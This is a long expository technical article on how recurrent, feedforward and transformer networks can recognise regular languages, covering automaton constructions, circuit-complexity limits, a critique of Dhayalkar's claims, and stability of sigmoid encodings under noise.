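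Both constructions repeat their patterns for each symbol, so their size grows in proportion to the alphabet. With one-hot inputs this growth can be avoided, although Svete and Cotterell argue that it is unavoidable in general. Minsky's units pair a state with the last symbol, but they can pair it with the previous state instead. The unit (p, q) is then on when the automaton has just moved from p to q. It receives weight 1 from every unit whose second member is p, weight 1 from every symbol that leads from p to q, and a bias of −1. Exactly one unit turns on at each step, and an automaton with n states needs n² units for an alphabet of any size. Svete and Cotterell's example is an automaton with three states, in which one symbol leads from the start to the second state and all other symbols lead to the third. This construction simulates it with nine units.

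### Languages with structure

These lower bounds concern most automata, but the automata people write down are rarely typical. For example, the minimal DFA for the binary strings whose r-th symbol from the end is 1 has 2ʳ states, but a network needs only r units in a chain. The first unit copies the input, and each of the others copies the unit before it. No network of threshold units could be smaller, because fewer than r units have fewer than 2ʳ joint values, too few to represent all the DFA's states.

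A language with a short description can often be recognized by a small network. A regular expression builds a language from single symbols by union, concatenation and repetition, and Šíma shows that order ℓ units are enough for any expression of length ℓ. In the construction in the lecture notes *Neuromata*, each occurrence of a 0 or 1 in the expression becomes a unit, which turns on when the string read so far can end at that place in the expression. Some expressions require order ℓ units, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

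Svete and Cotterell point to a linguistically motivated language that Hewitt and colleagues studied in 2020, which consists of correctly nested brackets of k types with at most m open at once. Each state of the minimal DFA is a list of the open brackets, so with 32 types and a depth of 4 there are 1 + 32 + 32² + 32³ + 32⁴ = 1,082,401 states, plus one for strings that have already broken the nesting or depth rules. Minsky's construction would need almost 70 million units.

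But the list fits into four slots, each with five bits for the type of bracket and one to mark the slot as occupied. An opening bracket moves every entry down one slot and writes its own type into the first. A closing bracket moves every entry up. An Elman network can do this in one update if it has two copies of the slots, one active after an opening bracket and the other after a closing bracket. The reason for the two copies is the same as the reason Minsky's network has several codes for a state. The copies take 48 units, and 13 more are enough to detect and record errors such as a closing bracket of the wrong type. The network's size grows with m log k, while the number of states grows like kᵐ. Cotterell and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Svete and others as a further source of savings for special classes of regular languages.

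### Alternating automata

Alternating automata are another way to describe languages compactly. They have existential states, which need only one successor to accept the rest of the string, and universal states, which need all their successors to accept it. An NFA is an alternating automaton whose states are all existential. In the 2026 paper on logic-gated networks, Dhayalkar claims that a network can simulate any alternating automaton with one unit per state, and that n units are therefore enough to recognise some languages for which an NFA needs 2ⁿ states.

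Because the construction combines predecessors instead of successors, it can reject strings that the automaton accepts and accept strings that the automaton rejects. Suppose an existential start state s leads on the symbol a to a universal state u, which is accepting. A third state r also leads to u on a, but nothing leads to r. The automaton accepts the string a because s has an accepting successor. In the network, u has two predecessors and turns on only if both are active. Only s is active, so the network rejects the string. Deleting r would make the network accept it, even though this cannot change the automaton's language, since no run reaches r.

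Evaluating the automaton from the end of the string avoids the problem. The vector that marks which states accept the empty remainder is (s, u, r) = (0, 1, 0). Reading the a then sets the entry for s to the OR over its only successor, u, which is 1, so the automaton accepts. In general, the vector of states that accept the remainder ay depends only on a and the vector for y. There are 2ⁿ such vectors, which proves the classical result that if an alternating automaton with n states recognises a language, a DFA with at most 2ⁿ states recognises the reversed strings. A network with n threshold units can carry out this computation exactly, provided it reads the last symbol first. The direction doesn't matter for NFAs, because a path from the start to an accepting state can also be followed backwards. Dhayalkar's rule is therefore correct for NFAs but fails once universal states are added.

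No choice of weights makes the claim true for a network that reads forwards. One counterexample is the set of strings whose 2ᵐ-th symbol from the end is 1. An alternating automaton can recognise these strings by counting the remaining symbols in binary, which takes a number of states proportional to m. A forward DFA needs 2^(2ᵐ) states, so a network that passes only zeros and ones from one symbol to the next needs at least 2ᵐ units. For m = 10, that is at least 1,024 units, compared with a small multiple of ten states for the alternating automaton. The exponential saving does hold for a network that starts at the end of the string.

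Dhayalkar's experiments do not measure the saving either. The reported "succinctness ratio" is 2ⁿ divided by n, without any check that the random automata needed NFAs of that size. The simulations of automata with 20 and 1,000 states matched all the reference answers. Since the theorem is false, either the program that produced those answers used the same forward rule, or the sampled strings did not reveal the difference. The first seems more likely, because Dhayalkar describes the result as a simulation of the automaton's "forward reachability semantics".

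### Reading a compact network

Minsky's network is large, but its state is easy to read because each unit is on in only one state. A network with fewer than n units cannot have a separate unit for every state. In a binary code, each state unit is on for about half of the states. In Indyk's code, each is on for about n^(3/4) states, which need have nothing in common because the numbering serves only to save units. The units of the bracket network are more meaningful. For example, one might indicate that the second-innermost open bracket has a 1 in the third place of its code. Still, examining the 61 units one at a time would not reveal the million states of the minimal DFA, although the network simulates that DFA exactly and the units together determine its state.

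## Can feedforward networks recognise regular languages?

Most of the networks so far use a loop to carry the state from one symbol to the next. A feedforward network has no loop, so it has to pass the state from layer to layer. In May 2025 Dhayalkar published two papers under the title *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, one on DFAs and the one on NFAs whose matrix updates came up earlier. The DFA paper gives each symbol its own layers. This construction works, but it does not prove the paper's conclusion that feedforward networks recognise the regular languages and no others.

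### One module per symbol

The construction uses a module that takes the one-hot codes of a state and a symbol and outputs the one-hot code of the next state. For n states and k symbols, the module has nk hidden ReLU units, the AND units described earlier, and an output layer that only adds. The hidden layer is needed because the transitions for parity contain an exclusive-or and so are not linearly separable, contrary to Dhayalkar's description. For strings of length T, Dhayalkar stacks T modules. Module t receives the state from module t − 1 and the t-th symbol directly from the input, and a readout after the last module adds up the entries for the accepting states.

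Since a module's output layer only adds, its sums can be folded into the next module's hidden layer. The result is Minsky's network of state–symbol units, with one copy for each symbol in the input string. For parity, each copy has four units, so a string of 1,024 symbols takes 4,096 units in 1,024 layers. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), course notes from the University of Notre Dame, starts from the same two-layer module but uses it as the repeated step of a recurrent network.

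This proves that for every DFA and every length T, some feedforward network gives the right answer on all strings of length T. Dhayalkar also compresses the states, using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about projections that roughly preserve distances, to map the n one-hot state vectors into about log n dimensions while keeping them some distance apart. One dimension is enough for this, because placing state i at the number i on a line keeps any two states at least 1 apart. As with binary codes, the difficulty is in computing the next code.

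### Where the boundary lies

Dhayalkar's boundary rests on a theorem that no feedforward network of fixed depth and width can decide the language aⁿbⁿ for strings of unbounded length. The proof of the corollary concludes that "Neural FSMs [finite-state machines] simulate exactly and only regular languages". The claim that they simulate regular languages exactly relies on networks that grow with T, whereas the claim that they simulate only regular languages relies on networks of fixed depth and width.

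The difference between parity and aⁿbⁿ disappears when both are tested in the same way. If the input length T is fixed, feedforward networks can decide any language, as noted earlier. A lookup network does so with one hidden ReLU unit for each member string of length T. Each unit has weight 1 from each of the T input units that are on for its string, and bias −(T − 1), so it outputs 1 for that string and 0 for every other. The readout adds up the units. Parity needs 2ᵀ⁻¹ hidden units, but aⁿbⁿ needs at most one, because it has at most one string of any given length. At length 20, this unit has weight 1 from "a" in each of the first ten positions, weight 1 from "b" in each of the last ten, and bias −19. By this measure, the non-regular language is easier. Dhayalkar's own proof about binary state codes uses the general fact that threshold networks can compute any finite Boolean function.

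A feedforward network with T input positions cannot read symbol T + 1, so no single network can recognise regular languages such as parity or "ends in 1" on strings of every length. It fails on the non-regular language aⁿbⁿ for the same reason.

Dhayalkar also claims in the proof that a network of depth D cannot distinguish aⁿbⁿ from aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ once n exceeds D. A network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units is a counterexample. It takes strings of up to 20 symbols, padded with zeros to 20 positions. Its n-th unit has weight 1 for each of the 2n symbols of aⁿbⁿ in its correct position, weight −1 for any symbol after position 2n, and bias −(2n − 1). This unit outputs 1 on aⁿbⁿ and 0 on every other string, so together the ten units recognise aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 10.

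Requiring every step to apply the same update to a finite set of state codes singles out the regular languages. Finiteness matters as much as sharing, because a shared update whose ReLU units can hold ever larger numbers could count the a's and the b's. But T copies of one update are an unrolled recurrent network, so the correct theorem is the one Kleene proved in 1951 for nets with loops.

### What the DFA experiments tested

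For parity, Dhayalkar trained unrolled networks with layers of width 32 instead of setting the weights by hand, using 2,000 random strings of a single length. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 1.0 at every length up to 7, then 0.9975 at length 8, 0.9942 at 9 and 0.9817 at 10. There are only 1,024 binary strings of length 10, and 2,000 random draws would include about 880 of them. Dhayalkar describes no separate test set, and even a fresh sample would consist mostly of strings from the training data. A network that had memorised its examples could therefore reach these scores.

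Dhayalkar presents the results as confirmation of the theorem, but a network with exact weights would make no mistakes at any length. A real check would set the weights as the proof prescribes, without training, and run all 1,024 strings. The experiments on single transitions have a similar problem. For automata with up to eight states and three symbols, Dhayalkar trained a module on every state–symbol pair (at most 24), and it learned them perfectly. With binary state codes and 32 states, training on all 64 pairs gave an accuracy of only 0.932, although exact weights exist.

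For aⁿbⁿ, Dhayalkar switched to a plain feedforward network, padded the strings to 20 positions, trained with n from 1 to 5, and tested with n from 6 to 10. The negative examples were strings aⁿbᵐ with m ≠ n. Accuracy was 0.508, about chance. The ten hand-set units described above solve this task without error, so such networks can represent a solution, but training did not find one.

The experiment differed from the parity runs in language, architecture and test lengths all at once, so it needed a regular language as a control, with the same network, padding and lengths. The control could label strings aⁿbᵐ by whether n and m leave the same remainder when divided by 3, which a DFA can track. If accuracy fell to chance there too, the result would have nothing to do with regularity. Accuracy probably would fall, because if the negative training strings were as short as the positive ones, no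 training string reached past position 10, and with zeros as padding the weights from later positions kept their random starting values.

### Three layers or T layers

The NFA paper's description of its network changed between versions. Dhayalkar claimed in the abstract of the first version, dated 30 May 2025, that a three-layer ReLU network of width at most proportional to n can recognise any regular language that has an n-state NFA, "without recurrence, memory, or approximation". This is false if the three layers must read the whole string, and parity is a counterexample.

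Suppose each layer has w units, where w does not depend on T. Changing the symbol at a given position from 0 to 1 either lowers a first-layer unit's input or does not. We can therefore sort the positions into at most 2ʷ groups, so that each unit's input moves in the same direction whichever position in a group changes. Take the largest group, which has at least T/2ʷ positions, set all other symbols to 0, and change the symbols in the group from 0 to 1 one at a time. Each unit's input moves in only one direction, so each unit switches on or off at most once. If T is large, there is a long stretch of changes in which no unit switches. Each unit is then either off or passes its input on unchanged, however the positions in that stretch are set, so the layer is a linear function of those positions. Repeating the argument for the other two layers leaves an output that is linear in the remaining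 symbols, and no threshold on a linear function can decide parity for even two symbols. The same proof works for any fixed number of layers, so at constant depth the width has to grow with the string's length.

A later version replaces the three layers with a "depth-unrolled" network with shared parameters. In it, Dhayalkar states that the depth grows linearly with the length of the string and that every step uses the same transition matrices, but still describes the network as free of recurrence. According to one proposition, the number of layers, like the number of parameters, is independent of the string's length, which contradicts the linear depth. Because the network shares its matrices across steps and its depth grows with the string, it is an unrolled recurrent network. *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2025) then extends the series to probabilistic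 automata.

### Composing maps in a tree

The unrolled network needs a layer for every symbol because it computes each state from the one before. But a network can instead combine the transition matrices before applying them to a state, as in the earlier calculation for 1101. Because matrix multiplication is associative, the network can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and continue until one matrix remains. For 1101, the product of the first pair leaves the parity states unchanged and the product of the second pair swaps them, so the next level produces a single swap. A string of length T takes log₂ T levels, rounded up, so 1,024 symbols take ten levels.

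Each level takes one layer. Let A be the matrix for a block of symbols and B the matrix for the block after it. The combined map sends qⱼ to qᵢ if, for some state qₖ, A sends qⱼ to qₖ and B sends qₖ to qᵢ. To compute this product, the network uses an AND unit for every triple (i, k, j), and the next level sums the units over k, again by folding the sums into its own weights. Each of the T − 1 products therefore needs n³ units. For parity on 1,024 symbols, the network has 8,184 units in ten layers, which is about twice as many units as the unrolled network has and about a hundredth of its depth.

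No part of this network represents the automaton's state partway through the string. For example, the units for symbols 513 to 1,024 encode which state the automaton would reach from each of its two states after reading that half of the string, regardless of what the first half contained. The network accepts the same strings as the automaton but does not simulate it step by step.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the string and updates all of them in parallel. In every layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Liu and colleagues proved that for every automaton and every T, a transformer with depth of order log T can output the automaton's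 state after each symbol. Its attention width grows in proportion to n and its feedforward width in proportion to n². They call a family of such networks a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. A lookup network and a network in which each of √T layers processes √T symbols also meet this definition, but their widths grow exponentially in T and √T respectively. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses the same pairwise strategy for ordinary multilayer networks.

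### Can the depth stay constant?

The tree still gets deeper as the string gets longer. Circuit complexity deals with the question of whether a fixed number of layers can be enough if the number of units grows only polynomially with T. Three of its classes matter here:

| Class | Depth | Gates | Regular languages in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | star-free | "ends in 1" |
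| TC⁰ | constant | the same, plus threshold gates | soluble, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | parity |
| NC¹ | order log T | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | all | tracking a ball under five shuffled cups |

The circuit classes AC⁰, TC⁰ and NC¹ are nested, each contained in the next. A feedforward network of threshold units with constant depth and polynomial size is a TC⁰ circuit, and the parity network with T counting units is an example. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, by a classical theorem of the 1980s. The tree construction puts every regular language in NC¹, since each matrix product takes a fixed number of gates for a given automaton.

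*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sets out this correspondence between circuits and languages, most of which dates from 1992. A regular language is star-free if its minimal DFA never counts modulo a number greater than 1. The correspondence assumes that some input symbol leaves every state unchanged, as 0 does in parity. Without such a symbol there are exceptions, such as the language of even-length strings. Its DFA counts modulo 2, but all strings of a given length get the same answer, so a circuit for that length only has to output a constant.

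The meaning of "soluble" comes from Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite automaton can be broken down into a cascade of simple components. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) explains that in a cascade of two automata, the second receives both the input and the state of the first, somewhat as in stacked network layers. For example, a counter modulo 4 is a cascade of two counters modulo 2. The first flips at every 1, and the second flips at a 1 only if the first was already at 1, as when carrying a digit in binary. The cascade may have more states than the original automaton, as long as the cascade's state determines the original's.

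The only components needed are flip-flops and simple groups. Nowak and colleagues define the flip-flop by the identity and two resets, the same three maps as in the transition monoid of "ends in 1". A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so each input permutes the states and loses no information. A simple group is one that cannot be broken down further. Counters modulo a prime number are simple groups, and all other simple groups are non-commutative, so the order of the inputs matters.

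Flip-flops and prime counters both take only a few layers. A circuit finds a flip-flop's state by locating the latest reset, which has only identities after it. It finds a counter's state by counting the relevant symbols and taking the remainder after division by the prime. It can compute these states for all positions at once and pass them to the next component. The number of components depends on the automaton and not on T, so the depth stays constant if the cascade has no simple groups other than prime counters. These are the soluble automata (Liu and colleagues write "solvable"), and star-free languages need only flip-flops.

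Liu and colleagues turned this into a theorem about transformers. For an automaton with n states, the depth is at most of order n² log n, whatever the length T of the string. The bound on the widths includes a term of the form n^(2ⁿ), which for five states is 5³², or about 2 × 10²², ignoring the constants in the exponent. Another term grows in proportion to T, because the feedforward part has to store the remainder for every possible count. Some automata need far fewer layers, and Liu and colleagues found a two-layer transformer for a walker on a row of n squares with a wall at each end.

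### Five cups and a ball

Non-commutative simple groups are where constant depth appears to run out. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each input symbol is an instruction to rearrange them. The automaton has only five states, the positions of the ball, but its transition monoid is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. This group contains A₅, the smallest non-commutative simple group, which consists of the 60 even permutations. (Liu and colleagues give 60 states for the smallest automaton of this kind, one for each element of A₅, but five states are enough to generate the group.)

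In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking such permutations is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The proof converts a circuit into a sequence of moves, each of which depends on one input bit. If the circuit outputs true, the moves combine into a certain cyclic permutation of all five cups. If it outputs false, every cup ends up where it began. Suppose P and Q are such sequences for two subcircuits, and P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ undo them. Then performing P, Q, P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ in that order computes the AND. If P changes nothing, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, and if Q changes nothing, P and P⁻¹ cancel. If both subcircuits output true, the result is again a cyclic permutation of all five cups, for a suitable choice of the two cycles. Negation takes only one extra fixed move. An AND makes the sequence up to four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of order 4ᵈ moves, which is polynomial in T when d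 is of order log T.

The trick fails in a commutative group, where P, Q, P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ always cancel. In a soluble group it works only up to a limited depth of nested ANDs, while in A₅ it works at any depth.

A constant-depth threshold network of polynomial size for the five cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, making TC⁰ equal to NC¹. Complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, still has to assume it. Under that assumption, log-depth trees are optimal for the five cups, up to a constant factor in depth for circuits of two-input gates, while every soluble automaton has a constant-depth shortcut.

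These shortcuts may still use different networks for different lengths. The same paper proves a stronger result for an idealised transformer in which each position averages over its best-matching predecessors and numbers have a precision of order log T bits. For any soluble automaton, a single transformer of this kind works at all lengths, and if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, this is true of no other automata. If the number of bits is instead fixed, ordinary attention in the paper's standard arithmetic can handle only automata that never return to a state they have left, so it cannot even compute parity.

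### Which shortcuts does training find?

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output the states of 19 automata on random strings of 100 symbols. Unlike in Dhayalkar's parity runs, memorisation could not have succeeded, because the models saw at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. For every automaton, including those for A₅ and for all permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. That success is consistent with Barrington's theorem, because the theorem concerns a fixed depth and ever longer strings, whereas a tree over 100 symbols has only seven levels. However, training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

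The high scores do not show which solution the models found. In the walker task, Liu and colleagues saw attention heads that located the most recent contact with a wall, a pattern that resembled their two-layer construction, but they did not claim that the trained networks matched their proofs in general. *Sequential Group Composition* also leaves open when training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or pairwise composition.

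Indirect evidence suggests that transformers trained on parity use a shortcut, counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is even. Such a network should fail on counts it has rarely seen. Fewer than one in 10,000 random 100-bit strings has under 30 or over 70 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, the transformers' accuracy dropped, and the errors depended on the number of 1s. Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfect in all these tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out its intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones, but that model takes one step per symbol and no longer uses a shortcut. These results partly supply the control missing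 from the aⁿbⁿ experiment, because parity is regular and a feedforward architecture still failed on it at unseen lengths.

Later tests on much longer inputs found the same weakness. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, in which a model must track variables through a series of assignments. Its four tiers allow variables that never change, that take new values, that add to themselves, and that swap values. The last tier contains the five-cup problem. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 assignments, learned the two easiest tiers at those lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy fell either immediately or at about ten times the training length, depending on how the model represented positions. They did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Models with recurrent layers, trained the same way,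 stayed accurate on the first three tiers up to 64,000 assignments.

The theory does not explain all of this. Even a fixed-precision transformer can track variables that never change in strings of any length, so when a trained one fails on long strings of them, the cause is its learned weights rather than the architecture's expressive power.

Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the two easier tiers without any training on the task. On the two harder tiers, they fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The limits on constant-depth networks apply to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every token it writes, so those limits alone do not explain these failures.

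## Does the simulation survive smooth activations and noise?

A threshold unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, so every update of Minsky's network starts from an exact encoding of the current state. A sigmoid unit only approaches 0 and 1, and tanh, a stretched sigmoid, only approaches −1 and 1. A unit that should be off therefore still sends a weak signal to other units, and the network feeds this error back when it processes the next symbol. If such errors grow, the codes of different states eventually become indistinguishable. In *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada describe the usual symptom, known as instability, in which trained networks behave like finite-state machines only up to a certain string length. Researchers accept this drawback of smooth units because gradient descent needs an activation function with a slope,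 and a threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump.

### A memory with one unit

The simplest case is a single unit that stores one bit, +1 or −1, and receives no further input:

h(t) = tanh(w h(t−1)).

If w is positive and at most 1, every update moves h towards 0. With w = 1 the decay is slow, and a unit that starts at 1 is still at about 0.04 after 1,000 steps. With w = 0.5 the value at least halves at each step. Even then, the unit keeps its bit forever in exact arithmetic, because h never reaches 0 or changes sign. But any disturbance larger than h can flip the sign, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds h to zero after about 150 steps.

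With w = 2, the unit keeps its bit. Since tanh(2 × 0.9575) = 0.9575, the value 0.9575 is a fixed point, and so is −0.9575. Both attract nearby values. For example, a unit that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96. The slope of tanh(2h) at either point is 0.17, so each update shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. At the third fixed point, 0, the slope is 2 and small errors double. The unit never outputs exactly 1, but it stays near 0.96 once it gets there. Every w above 1 gives such a pair of stable values.

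### Weights that keep an automaton stable

In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles used the same effect to encode whole automata. Their networks are second-order, with one sigmoid unit per state and weights all set by a single number H, the weight strength. Each weight that was 1 in the exact second-order construction becomes H, and every state unit has the bias −H/2. A single predecessor with value s thus gives the next unit the input H(s − 1/2), which is positive if the predecessor is on and negative if it is off. They also put a weight of −H from a unit to itself for each symbol that leads out of its state, and add one unit that gives the answer. For n states and k symbols, the network has n + 1 units and at most three nonzero weights for each pair of state and symbol, or order n units and order nk weights in total.

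Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, leave out the negative weights, which makes the mechanism easier to follow. In the parity automaton, each state has exactly one predecessor for each symbol, so a unit with value x passes on 1/(1 + e^(−H(x − 1/2))) whatever the symbol. This is the tanh memory on a scale from 0 to 1, with w = H/4, so H must exceed 4. With H = 8 and the input 1101, the units for "even" and "odd" start at (1, 0) and go to (0.018, 0.982), (0.979, 0.021), (0.979, 0.021) and (0.021, 0.979). The errors settle at 0.021. With H = 3, the unit that should be on has fallen to 0.62 after the fourth symbol, the other has risen to 0.38, and both approach 1/2.

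States with several predecessors are harder to simulate because the weak signals from all of them add up. At H = 8, the simulation can fail on an automaton with 101 states. Suppose the start state leads to itself on both symbols. The other hundred states form ten groups of ten, and on a, each group leads to a different one of ten states among the hundred. On b, those ten states all lead to a single state q. After the first symbol, every unit except the start state's is at 0.018. If the second symbol is a, ten signals of 0.018 raise each of the ten units to 0.07. If the third is b, ten signals of 0.07 raise q's unit to 0.85. The network then has two states switched on at once, the start state and q.

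A larger H prevents this. If a state has at most p predecessors for any one symbol, a low signal of size x can grow in one update to at most 1/(1 + e^(−H(px − 1/2))). For large enough H this function has a stable fixed point close to 0. Because the function increases with x, a signal that starts below the fixed point stays below it, for strings of any length. High signals stay above a second fixed point close to 1 by the same argument. Omlin and Giles based their proof on these fixed points, whereas Carrasco and colleagues simply look for a ceiling on low signals and a floor under high signals that one update preserves. For the logistic sigmoid they obtain these values:

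| Most predecessors (p) | Smallest H | Low signals at most | High signals at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 4 | just under 0.5 | just over 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 0.028 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 | 0.997 |

The readout unit must meet the same condition, with the number of accepting states in place of p. The required H grows very slowly with the number of predecessors and is about 37 for a million of them.

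Omlin and Giles tested their encoding on random DFAs with 10, 100 and 1,000 states in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In their worst-case analysis, the required H depends on the number of states, but the H these automata needed stayed almost constant across the three sizes. This may be because states in random DFAs have few predecessors. In the table, the state with the most predecessors for a given symbol typically has only five or six in a DFA with 1,000 states.

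Carrasco and colleagues searched for the smallest H that worked in practice. For random machines generated with 200 states, tested on 200 random strings of 2,000 symbols, it was between 54% and 78% of the theoretical value when each output only had to be on the correct side of 0.5. In smaller machines, the H that sufficed for all strings of up to 20 symbols was within 0.02 of the H needed for 2,000 symbols. This is expected from the fixed points, because errors either settle within a few steps or soon grow too large.

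The method works for more than one architecture. Carrasco and colleagues apply it to any continuous, bounded, positive and strictly increasing activation function, and to Elman networks with Minsky's state–symbol units, where the bias becomes −3H/2. They also cite Šíma's 1997 proof that any recurrent threshold network can be converted into a stable sigmoid one, which covers the compact networks of Indyk and of Horne and Hush. In *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) add a stack, a memory in which only the top entry is accessible. They show that if every value is within ε of its ideal before an update, then a large enough H keeps it within ε afterwards. By induction, values that start within ε of their ideals stay within ε after every update.

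Stability makes training harder. A unit close to 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning its output hardly responds to its input. In the one-unit memory with w = 2, the slope of 0.17 that removes errors also shrinks the training signal from earlier steps, to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its size over ten steps. Carrasco and colleagues therefore look for small weights, so that a network with a partly known automaton built in can learn the rest. Nevertheless, in the experiments of *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), training with a little noise in the activation function pushed units into saturation, and the hidden states formed compact clusters with deterministic transitions between them.

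### What every robust network has in common

These networks have separate regions for separate states by design. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a recurrent network must have such regions if it performs a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that its answers stay correct when bounded noise disturbs the hidden state at every step. The space of hidden states then contains a separate closed region with nonempty interior for each state of the minimal DFA. Without noise, any correct network has a decoder to the minimal DFA, but the set of points that decode to one state can be arbitrarily thin or scattered. With noise, each region must have some thickness, because if the noise can move the hidden state anywhere within a distance η, all the points it can reach must give the same answers on every continuation.

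Loops in the automaton correspond to attractors in the network. If a string leads from q back to q, reading it maps the region of q into itself with a margin for noise. Repeating the string therefore draws the hidden state towards an attracting set inside the region. A robust parity network must have at least two such sets for the string 11, one for "even" and one for "odd". The one-unit memory has two attractors if w exceeds 1. If w is positive but at most 1, the only attractor is 0, so the unit cannot hold a bit robustly, even though its sign stays correct forever in exact arithmetic.

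Casey also concluded that robust networks recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in the proof, which assumed that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many separate regions with an interior. The interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many: 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The conclusion is still correct, because noise gives every region a minimum volume. If the noise can shift each of d units by any amount up to η, and outputs range from 0 to 1, every region has a volume of at least ηᵈ, so at most 1/ηᵈ regions fit. With three units and noise of 0.1, the limit is 1,000.

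### Noise with a limit

Maass and Orponen proved a stronger result than the repaired corollary. They showed that networks recognise only regular languages under almost any noise with a reasonably smooth probability density, even if the networks are allowed to err with some fixed probability below 1/2. Such noise therefore removes the extra power that Siegelmann and Sontag obtained from exact rational numbers.

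The theorem assumes that the hidden state is bounded, and an experiment in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) suggests that this assumption matters. The experiment added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to networks trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, which require counting. The accuracy of an Elman network fell from 100% to 49.9%. An LSTM, whose memory cells can hold ever larger numbers, stayed at 99.9%.

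Maass and Orponen showed, on the other hand, that for every regular language there is a noise bound η > 0 such that some recurrent network recognises the language without errors under any noise within that bound. The one-unit memory with w = 2 shows why the noise must be limited. Noise of at most η cannot push h from above a to below a if tanh(2a) − η is at least a. The difference tanh(2a) − a is largest at a = 0.44, where it is 0.266. So disturbances of up to 0.26 at every step, even if an adversary chooses them, never bring a stored +1 below 0.44. At 0.27, an adversary can flip the bit by pushing in the same direction for enough steps.

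Maass and Orponen point out that the distance noise moves a value is not a good measure of the harm it does. Noise that turns every output x into something very close to −x moves some values a long way, but a network can compensate for the change of sign. Noise that moves x to an arbitrary point in a somewhat larger neighbourhood of x destroys more information.

### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise can produce disturbances of any size, though large ones are rare. Because of this, recurrent networks with Gaussian noise recognise only definite languages, as Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*. In a definite language, the last r symbols decide membership, for some fixed r. (The language may include or exclude each string shorter than r.) That rules out parity and even the set of binary strings that begin with 0, which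 a three-state DFA recognises. More units or larger weights do not help, even if the designer can also choose the noise parameters.

The proof bounds how much earlier symbols can affect the network's output. Gaussian noise can move the network from any hidden state to any region of the state space, and for a given network the probability of this has a positive lower bound. Each update can therefore be split into two cases. With some probability c, the new hidden state comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the old state or the symbol, and otherwise it comes from a distribution that may depend on both. After the first case occurs, the network retains no information about the input up to that point. The probability that it has not occurred in r steps is (1 − c)ʳ, so the acceptance probabilities of two strings with the same last r symbols differ by at most this amount. A network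 that is right with probability at least 0.9 accepts members with probability at least 0.9 and non-members with probability at most 0.1, a gap of at least 0.8. Once (1 − c)ʳ is below 0.8, the network must therefore classify the two strings the same way. This happens at r = 23 when c = 0.01, and at about r = 223,000 when c is one in a million.

Suppose noise flips a parity bit with probability 0.001 at each step. This is the same as replacing the bit with a fair coin toss with probability 0.002, so c = 0.002. After 1,000 steps, the probability that no coin toss has occurred is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135. In the remaining cases the bit is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability 0.135 + 0.865/2, or about 57%. After 5,000 steps it is right 50.002% of the time. A smaller flip rate only slows the decline. At an average of one flip per billion steps, accuracy falls to 57% after a billion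 steps. If noise flips the bit for "ends in 1" at the same rate of 0.001, the answer is right 99.9% of the time at every length, because each symbol overwrites the bit and any error in it.

To prove the positive half of the theorem, Maass and Sontag store the most recent symbols in a chain of units and compute the answer from them with a feedforward network. The noise enters before the activation function, so multiplying all weights and thresholds by a large factor makes the noise unlikely to change any output noticeably. Errors still occur, but they leave the chain along with the symbols they affect.

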